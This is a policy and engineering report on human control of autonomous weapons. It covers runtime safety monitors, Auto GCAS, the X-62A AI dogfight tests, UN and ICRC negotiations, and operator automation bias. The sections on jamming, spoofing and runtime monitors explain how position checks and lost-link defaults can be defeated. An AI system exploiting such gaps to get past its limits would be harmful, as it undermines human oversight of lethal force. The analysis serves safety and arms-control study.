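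Some munitions will come down without exploding, and a live one in a field is in effect a landmine. Self-destruction removes most of them. Self-deactivation, for example a fuse that can't fire once its battery is flat, makes most of the rest harmless. If self-destruction fails in 2 per cent of 1,000 munitions that find no target, 20 remain. If self-deactivation fails in 5 per cent of those, about one can still explode. This assumes the two failures are unrelated, so testers should recover the duds and look for a common cause.

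Designers also have to decide what happens when the munition loses radio contact and nobody can stop it. In the setting where an operator approves each strike, the munition cannot receive approval without a signal. In the other setting, it could attack without any link. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a page by the campaign group Article 36, quotes a report of weapons built to attack this way, with a "fire, forget and find" capability.

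The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require the opposite default. An uncrewed system that lost contact could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not selected beforehand. The bill would also require limits on time, area and targets that a system could not widen by itself, and the system would have to break off any engagement it could not complete within them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already calls for limits on time and area.

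The bill's wording on lost contact mentions general classes of target, which leaves room for a developer to argue that a crew who chose "armoured vehicles" before launch had already made the selection, and that the munition could carry on without a link. It would be easier to test a rule that forbade any dive unless the munition had received a valid signal from the crew within the last two seconds. Testers could then cut the link at every stage of flight, including halfway through a dive.

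### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the system as it runs, can enforce many of these limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the usual design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. The monitor checks the proposed action and the vehicle's current state against a limit. It passes a safe action through unchanged, and a backup controller modifies or replaces an unsafe one.

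In the munition, this could work as follows:

1. The recogniser flags a vehicle, and the guidance software proposes a dive at a particular point.
2. The monitor checks that the point lies inside the area with a margin for position error, that impact will come before the 30 minutes are up, and that the crew's signal is recent.
3. If every check passes, the dive begins. If any check fails, the munition goes on circling, or it makes its warhead safe and comes down in an empty field that the crew chose before launch.
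4. The monitor repeats the checks many times a second until the munition can no longer pull out.

The monitor has to step in before the munition reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a wall. The car breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but by the time it is two feet away at 100 miles per hour, braking can't prevent the crash. They distinguish the "constraint set", all states in which the vehicle is not yet breaking a rule, from the smaller "safe set", the states from which its controller can keep it from ever breaking one. If the munition has a 30-minute limit and a dive takes 12 seconds, it has to begin its last dive by 29 minutes and 48 seconds.

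This division of labour makes verification easier because the monitor's checks don't depend on how the recogniser works, so engineers need not verify the monitor again each time developers retrain the recogniser. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) treats this approach as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. However, the guarantee depends on a model of how the vehicle moves, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it fails if the real vehicle behaves significantly differently. For example, a munition with a damaged wing might need longer to pull out than the monitor allows.

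Monitors can also conflict. One that prevents crashes may command a climb while another that enforces a boundary commands a turn, so designers have to decide in advance which takes priority. NASA has worked on this problem with small drones that had both kinds of monitor and a forced-landing system.

Hobbs and colleagues add that using a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. The munition could stay within every limit and still hit a bus in the middle of its permitted area.

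### Two cases from aviation

The best-established monitor of this kind keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes software that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations. If a crash is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The US Air Force began installing the system, called Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

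Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the company was still using those figures in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop it, so the percentage deserves some caution, but the video of the 2016 rescue is hard to explain unless the system worked.

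The ground is an unusually convenient hazard. It stays still, surveyors have mapped it, and an aircraft can measure its own height and speed.

The designers also ranked their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. If it can't verify its sensor readings, it leaves the flying to the pilot. A munition's monitor must instead block the strike when the position reading looks doubtful. If it switched itself off, the recogniser would be free to strike just when the boundary had become unreliable. The requirement to avoid interference does apply to weapons. FAA VAIL Project notes that pilots turn off systems that interfere constantly, and crews would probably look for a way around a monitor that kept stopping good strikes.

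The X-62A is a modified F-16 that machine-learning programs have flown in mock combat against a human pilot in another F-16. The Air Force and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, carried out 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Machine learning had long been kept out of such flying because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

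The programs had learned in simulators that had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that a "safety trip system" let engineers update a program and fly it again within hours. The method's main practical advantage is that the limits protected the aircraft while developers kept changing the software.

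The flights are weak evidence about the programs. By the formula for faultless trials, 21 flights without a takeover would show only that pilots need to take over on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights, and even that assumes every flight used the same program. The pilots never used the switch in the dogfights, so those flights also don't show how well it works in an emergency, and a munition has no safety pilot aboard to use it.

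### What a monitor cannot measure

The munition can measure its position without using the recogniser, so a fault in the recogniser does not affect the measurement. A satellite receiver gives one reading, and motion sensors that track every turn and change of speed since launch give another.

"No civilians present" is a different kind of limit because the monitor would have to find people in images, which relies on the same uncertain perception it is supposed to guard against. A second recogniser would catch some errors, but smoke or low sun could mislead both. A heat camera would be more independent, but it could still miss many people. If it detects 95 per cent of people in the open but nobody under a roof, and two thirds of the people in a village are indoors, it will find fewer than a third of them. An image showing no people would then be very poor evidence that the village was empty.

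Engineers can replace the condition they care about with one they can measure. They might forbid strikes within 500 metres of any building on the map, or on any road. The monitor can then enforce the rule by position alone, but somebody must still check that the map is right. The target record for the school in Minab was years out of date, and a perfect monitor using that record would not have blocked the strike. Maps also don't show a family sheltering in a barn or a bus that has left the road. Protecting these people depends on what the crew sees shortly before launch and on how soon the munition's time limit expires.

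Jamming can make even position, which is normally easy to measure, uncertain. When the munition loses its satellite signal, it has to rely on its motion sensors, whose errors accumulate. Suppose the position error starts at 10 metres and grows by one metre per second. After five minutes, the munition may be 310 metres from where its software places it. The monitor can allow for this by moving each boundary inwards by the possible error. This would shrink a permitted area of 100 square kilometres to about 88 after five minutes and about 57 after 20. A munition confined to one square kilometre would have no permitted area left after about eight minutes and would have to stop attacking.

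Spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false satellite signals, is worse because the munition's reported position still looks reliable. A sudden jump of two kilometres would contradict the motion sensors, so the monitor could reject it. But a false drift of half a metre per second would stay within the sensors' normal error and, after 20 minutes, put the munition 600 metres from its reported position. Where spoofing is likely, the monitor should apply the wider margin from the start, even if the satellite signal looks healthy.

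If jamming cuts the radio link, the munition should not strike in either setting and should pull out of any dive it still can, because nobody can call off the attack. It can circle until the link returns or the time runs out. If it has also lost satellite positioning, it may miss the empty field chosen for its descent, so it should make the warhead safe before it comes down.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

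The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders have to judge in advance whether every strike such a weapon might make would be lawful, and that they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

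The proposed treaty would allow these weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a lorry that carries soldiers for one afternoon, which is a military objective only while it is used that way, and a similar lorry may be full of fleeing civilians. The treaty would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it may engage. The weapon could be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person would have to be able, as far as feasible, to supervise it and deactivate it in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

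The paper gives no figures for area, duration or number of strikes, so an engineer couldn't yet test a weapon against its limits. It does point to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object. The invented munition would satisfy the rule on targets if it struck only tanks, but its original search area, which included farms and a main road, would clearly break the rule on civilians.

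The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first kind is designed or used to target people. Soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious are protected from attack, and their status can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to raise a rifle to fire. No simple measurement separates the two, so a runtime monitor would be of little use.

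The second ban covers weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Parts of the paper focus on machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after activation, and a ban limited to that would not cover the munition's fixed recogniser. But its final recommendations list weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to learning after activation. A developer could answer that a boundary around empty desert makes the effects predictable even if the recogniser remains opaque, but the ICRC also asks that users understand how the weapon functions. Over empty desert, that extra requirement seems to protect few civilians, but it matters a great deal wherever the crew may be wrong about who is there.

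### Military objections

An enemy can exploit fixed limits. Tank crews can wait out a short time limit or park close to houses, and a jammer can trigger the default for lost contact. Suppose the munition destroys a tank on half of its flights when nobody interferes, and jamming stops it on four flights in ten. Then 100 munitions destroy 30 tanks instead of 50. If the enemy learns of the default and buys enough jammers to stop eight flights in ten, 100 munitions destroy only 10. This costs the army money, and the surviving tanks may kill some of its soldiers.

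The army can avoid part of this disadvantage. Crews can change the boundaries and times with every launch, so the enemy can't plan around them. A jammer gives away its location by transmitting, which lets the army attack it with other weapons. If an operator had approved an attack on a particular tank before the link failed, the default could also let the munition finish that attack, as the U.S. Senate bill would. The operator could no longer abort if a bus pulled up beside the tank, so this exception should last only seconds. A commander may still attack a tank among houses with a weapon aimed by a person, if the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

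The objection is strongest for defence against many missiles or drones at once, where waiting for a person could mean losing the ship. The bill would exempt from its advance review supervised systems that defend crewed platforms or installations against such attacks, unless they operate over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. An exception makes sense here because incoming missiles are easier to tell from civilian objects than tanks are from tractors.

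The ICRC replies that its limits largely match what armed forces already do. Most autonomous weapons now in use attack objects such as missiles and radars where no civilians are present, and almost all have a human supervisor. The ICRC also argues that earlier bans still allowed useful weapons, since the treaty against anti-personnel mines did not stop states from developing anti-vehicle mines. But it describes a trend towards more kinds of target and looser conditions of use. An army that wants munitions to search for targets along roads behind the front would lose a significant capability under these limits.

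Such an army may also fear that its enemies will not accept the same limits. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. It concludes that bans work best before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as with blinding lasers in 1995. Anews reports that in November 2026, states meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be legally binding. If accounts of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia are right, such weapons are already in use, and it is too late to act before they reach the battlefield.

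## What human control of a weapon means

A boundary or a timer protects civilians only if somebody chooses it sensibly for the place and the day. Human control here means a person's real ability to direct, limit and stop the use of force. Almost every government agrees that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but that agreement leaves most questions open. In September 2026 Russia called human control an important element of compliance with humanitarian law, but said in the same statement that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on these weapons. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in Geneva. The official phrases for human control differ on how much of this ability a person needs, and when.

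### The competing definitions

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes token involvement, such as a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but it doesn't specify how much control is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin on the UN talks, reports Article 36's view that such terms are an "overarching shorthand". More specific rules have to give them substance, covering the context in which a weapon operates and how well people understand the weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2026) likewise calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful control.

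On this view, the crew of the invented munition would have to know what tends to mislead the recogniser, where the munition may go and for how long. A crew without that knowledge would lack meaningful control even if it approved every strike. It is less clear whether the phrase "meaningful control" also requires somebody to approve every strike. Bruun and colleagues think that states which use it imply a person constantly making analytical decisions, while Article 36's emphasis on context leaves room for control through limits that people set beforehand.

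In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly, with two conditions. The first, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, "tracing", is that its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

Suppose a commander has a reason to attack a tank but a stronger reason to hold fire if an ambulance pulls up beside it. A munition that attacks anyway fails the tracking condition, even if the crew is watching the video. The tracing condition fails if the engineers understand the target-recognition software but don't know where the army will use it, while the crew knows where it will be used but doesn't understand the software. The two conditions permit a weapon that nobody supervises, provided that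 it responds to the right reasons and someone understood it well enough to take responsibility for it. Testers can partly check whether a weapon meets these conditions, for example by parking a dummy ambulance beside a target and counting how often the munition breaks off its attack.

American policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon reviews autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and people can exercise that judgement before launch. The phrase alone would permit a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, but Directive 3000.09, the policy it comes from, also calls for limits on time and area.

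The UN's phrase came from a group of government experts that met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, the group wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The draft listed measures by which states should ensure it:

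- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" build in self-destruction or self-deactivation;
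- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. Because the fourth measure uses "and/or", a munition that nobody can call back would satisfy it if it reliably destroyed itself. In its no-approval setting, the invented munition could meet most of the measures with a fixed recogniser, a firm boundary and a self-destruct timer. It would probably fail the measure on anticipating effects if the crew launched it over the original area, with its 2,000 civilian vehicles.

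### Where the loop labels fail

"In the loop" means a person approves each engagement, and "on the loop" means a person supervises the system and can stop an engagement. Neither label specifies how long the person has, what she can see, or whether her superiors will punish her for refusing. An operator may approve a strike on one vehicle after studying it for five minutes, or approve a list of 80 targets after reading the first page, and both count as being in the loop.

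People also define the labels differently. The revised US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes systems with a "human in the loop" as ones "in which a human initiates actions". A crew initiates an action when it launches the munition, so under this wording the munition could have a human in the loop even when set to pick its own target. Under the usual definition, it does not have one in that setting.

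### The ship's gun

Suppose a warship's close-in gun has a range of 2 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in less than seven seconds. A sailor can't approve each burst in that time, so she isn't in the loop. She supervises the gun, but she could hardly assess a single engagement and stop it, so describing her as on the loop overstates her control.

Even so, the crew has a good deal of control. It decides when to switch the gun on, the gun fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship, and the sea nearby is usually empty. Fast approach is a reasonable proxy for the reason to fire, so the gun mostly passes the tracking test. It would fail the test if a friendly jet came in low and fast, so the crew has to know about such flights and switch the gun off in time.

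Singapore raised a similar case at the expert group's final session, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland and others had proposed that people must be able to put their judgement into effect throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the wording meant only that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it to the system at that point. On Norway's reading, the gun is acceptable because the crew can act on news of a friendly aircraft before it comes into range. The gun example also shows that a workable standard can't require people to approve every shot.

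### The munition in its two settings

An operator can approve every strike and still have barely any meaningful control. This would be the case if she saw only a four-second clip with no map, had never learned how the recogniser fails, and received a reprimand for every tank that escaped. Giving her two minutes, a second camera, a map of recent civilian traffic and a real right to refuse would make her control meaningful, even with the munition on the same setting. Experiments are needed to find out how often operators catch a machine's errors.

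The expert group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon may cover the munition even in this setting. Before the group adopted its report, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do. He added, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day, that the designer's purpose and the system's primary function do not decide whether a system fits it. A munition that can strike without approval would therefore count as autonomous whichever setting the crew had chosen. This is sensible, because a crew can change the setting in a moment and no outsider could tell. A manufacturer could keep its munition from counting as autonomous by selling a version without the no-approval setting.

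In the setting without approval, people control the munition mainly through the conditions of its launch. The ICRC said in the debate transcribed by the United Nations that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In the original search area, the munition is about twice as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as an armoured one, so the crew does not control its effects. The crew may have enough control if it has just confirmed that tanks are standing in one otherwise empty square kilometre and gives the munition five minutes to search there.

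The chair also recorded that a weapon remains within the UN description if the system itself picks the object from a category of targets. Under that description, then, a crew does not select the target by choosing "armoured vehicles" before launch. The chair distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. "The six tanks now parked by the bridge" would be a specific group, though the munition would still need some way to tell those six from a seventh vehicle that arrived later.

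### A commander who approves everything at dawn

Suppose a commander approves an operation at six in the morning. Forty munitions will attack an armoured column that he expects on a certain road at noon, and nobody will review the decision in between.

Whether the delay between approval and strike is acceptable depends on how fast the facts behind the approval change. A bunker will still be there days after a commander approves a strike on it. But if half the vehicles at a given spot drive away every hour, 89 per cent will still be there after ten minutes and less than 2 per cent after six hours. By noon the column may have left this road, and families may be using it to flee.

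Most of the definitions give no clear answer here. A human made the decision, and an official could call the level of judgement appropriate. Israel argued at the UN talks that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating parameters and plan a mission. It objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use. Norway accepted that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. Its reason was that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty of precautions, requires constant care, and so reassessment as circumstances change.

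For vehicles on a road, Norway has the better argument. A drone flight over the road at ten minutes to twelve, with an officer who can cancel the attack, would make the dawn approval much easier to defend. Without either, the commander has approved a prediction he cannot correct. Israel's position is more persuasive for the bunker, but somebody should still check that civilians haven't taken shelter inside.

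### The case for requiring human control

One argument for human control is that the law requires human judgement. No sensor can measure whether the likely death of a farmer is excessive compared with the value of destroying a tank. A person has to weigh the two. The December draft states that humanitarian law places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

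Several governments hold that the law prescribes results and leaves the method open. Israel wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome, not the decision-making process. Singapore pointed out that the law judges a weapon by its expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States regards judgement and control as useful guidance on how to comply but not as existing legal requirements, while Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the law already implicitly requires them.

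The objection succeeds against any rule that a person must approve each shot, but it is weaker against a requirement for some form of control. An attacker has a duty to call off a mistaken strike, and he can't do that if he can neither observe nor recall the weapon. He would have to set such tight limits beforehand that no bus could plausibly appear.

The second argument concerns responsibility. Panama told the expert group that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon led to a war crime. For compensation, the law could name the commander who ordered the launch, for example, whether or not he controlled what followed, because a state can pay without anyone being guilty. But imprisoning a crew for hitting a bus that it could neither foresee nor save would be unjust, and it would deter nobody, since the crew had no better option once the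 munition was in the air.

Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander might take great care, studying every report and launching in good faith, but use a weapon that nobody was able to restrain. If the rules require only care, the commander has met them however the weapon behaved.

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to dignity. They think it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, however accurate it is, because it matches a pattern and cannot recognise a human being. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". But an artillery shell fired over a hill cannot recognise a human being either, and many people under attack would care more about their chance of survival than about who made the decision. The argument is strongest where software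 selects individual people as targets and weak when applied to a gun that shoots down missiles.

A government can support the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people without accepting the argument from dignity. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applies the ban to any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and also cites risks beyond the battlefield as reasons for it. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law permits police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

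The last argument for human control is that people catch errors, though an operator may be tired, hurried or misled by the same image that misled the recogniser. An army cannot measure dignity, but it can measure how often an operator catches errors. If she rarely does, she should not count as a safeguard merely because she is human.

### Speed and lost communications

Advocates of greater autonomy argue that human control takes time that armies no longer have. The revised US doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

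The ship's gun shows that this is sometimes true, because the missile forces a decision within seven seconds. A tank parked in an orchard imposes no such deadline, and many targets fall in between. Suppose a rocket launcher will drive off three minutes after firing, the munition needs one minute to reach it, and an operator needs 40 seconds to check the picture. She has time. But if three headquarters must approve the strike in turn and each takes a minute, the launcher escapes. The approval chain causes this delay, so the army could let the operator decide alone instead of removing her from the decision.

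Lost communications are harder to deal with because jamming makes direct control impossible. Many states therefore accept indirect control through measures such as the boundary and the time limit. Canada told the expert group that both direct and indirect measures could count as human control, and that people could take them before or during an attack.

Indirect control still works when the link to the weapon is jammed, but it cannot respond to anything new, such as a bus that enters the area after the link has failed. This limitation matters less for a weapon that targets warships in an empty stretch of sea, and such a weapon might reasonably continue for a few minutes without the link.

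### What the UN expert group agreed

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains elements of a possible instrument and is not a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

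In den Bosch summarised the contents at the preparatory meeting that the United Nations transcribed. They include:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict;
- measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, underpinned by a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects;
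- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Italy noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly under the agreed text.

The phrase "control and human judgment" replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The change of order was one of the main disputes of the final week. Israel thought readers might take the older phrase to require ongoing human control while a system operates. Pakistan feared that the new one attached "human" only to judgement, so a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Britain supported the change on the grounds that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs, which is true, since a software boundary also controls a munition. Pakistan answered that people set the boundary, so the control is still human.

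States also disagreed over whether the measures for exercising control were obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied from case to case. Israel saw them as practical tools that states might use where appropriate, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. This matters for assurance because if a limit on duration is only an example of good practice, a developer can skip it and still claim to comply, and a tester has no requirement to test against.

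States disagree about whether a weapon should be able to change its own targets and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a provision in the draft that would allow only a human to make such changes. Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Suppose the munition finds no tanks in its one square kilometre and widens the search to three. The draft would require a person to authorise that, while Israel's wording would let the munition do it alone if the wider search was lawful, even though the crew had judged only the original area. France still listed limits on such changes among the unfinished matters after the report was adopted.

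Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. The group says the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The last point may be slightly too pessimistic, since the chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had read a similar American phrase as including human rights law wherever it applies in a war.

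The loss of "predictability" and "reliability" matters most for safety evidence. The ICRC had called the life-cycle requirements essential to meaningful human control, and these included adequate predictability and reliability in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander who limits the munition to one square kilometre needs to know how reliably it stays within that area. A reviewer can still ask for test results under the surviving requirement to understand a weapon's effects, but an explicit duty to make the weapon reliable would have given stronger grounds.

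### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them made up a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. It wanted a protocol that would distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It argued that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States praised the agreed text but wanted more time, probably several years, with subgroups on legal and technical issues. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they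 apply the law to these weapons. This exchange could be useful even without a treaty if states disclosed more than their policies.

About 100 countries supported binding rules at the review conference in November, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations, but their proposal failed to win consensus. Anews reports that the conference instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and noted that a binding treaty remained possible.

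The ICRC, which still wants a treaty containing both of its proposed bans, regretted the missed opportunity. It pointed to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it in another forum. The General Assembly does not need consensus, and Bruun and colleagues note that states negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN. South Africa and India have warned against splitting the talks between forums. A separate treaty could define human control strictly, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the three main opponents would probably stay out. An agreement that includes them is likely to leave much of the definition to each government, as the September text does.

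### The revised American targeting doctrine

While those talks continued, the US military approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which its forces decide what to attack. It approved the doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it publicly. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

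The document also warns forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It accepts that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A presidential memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" may change.

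Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical, and it does not specify how much time or information the human has.

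"Initiates actions" could cover anything from turning a surveillance camera towards a suspicious lorry to launching a missile. Monitoring is enough for the camera, because a wrong turn does no harm and someone can reverse it. Whether it is enough for the missile depends on how quickly strikes follow one another. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the monitoring around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. If AI made strikes ten times as frequent and the number of officers stayed the same, each would have less than a minute and a half to check whether the target was still military.

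## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

The number of software mistakes an operator catches when she approves each strike depends on her time, information and training. Defenders of AI in targeting often assume that she will catch them.

### The difference an operator makes

In the search area used earlier to show the effect of rare targets, the recogniser raised 19 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Suppose each alert goes to an operator as a request to strike. An attentive operator who rejects 80 per cent of the false alerts lets about 4 through, while a tired operator who rejects 30 per cent lets about 14 through. The tired operator therefore approves more than three times as many wrong strikes, even though the weapon and written procedure are the same and a human approves every strike in both cases.

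Operators also reject correct alerts, so the table, which uses invented rates, includes both kinds of error.

| Operator | False alerts approved | Correct alerts approved | Share of approved strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 20 | 19 | 49% |
| Rejects 30% of false alerts and no correct ones | about 14 | 19 | 58% |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones | about 4 | about 17 | 81% |
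| Rejects 80% of all alerts | about 4 | about 4 | 49% |

The operator in the last row stops as many wrong strikes as the alert operator, but she can't tell tanks from buses. Cancelling four strikes in five at random would give the same result. Both operators would get the same score in a trial that counted only rejected false alerts, so testers also need to measure how often operators reject correct alerts.

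A heavy workload can keep even a good operator from catching the machine's errors. If all 39 alerts arrive within half an hour, she has about 46 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, she can check only 20. If she approves the other 19 unchecked to keep up, about 12 wrong strikes will go ahead instead of 4. If those 19 lapse instead, only about 2 will, but more than half the tanks will escape.

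### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled a tank. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by overlooking an ambulance that the software did not mark.

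The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. This can also kill people, for example if a crew ignores a correct warning that the vehicle ahead is friendly and fires on it.

Operators tend to pay less attention when a machine is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore weaken the human check on it. For example, if developers cut false alerts from 20 to 10, but the operator becomes less attentive and rejects only 30 per cent of them instead of 80 per cent, the number of wrong strikes rises from 4 to 7.

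Operators' skills can also fade, because leaving routine identification to the software gives them less practice at it. They still have to take over in the cases the software handles worst.

### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained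 or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the easiest to influence. The estimated chance that people would switch their answer after an AI's advice was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent among those with moderate familiarity, and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

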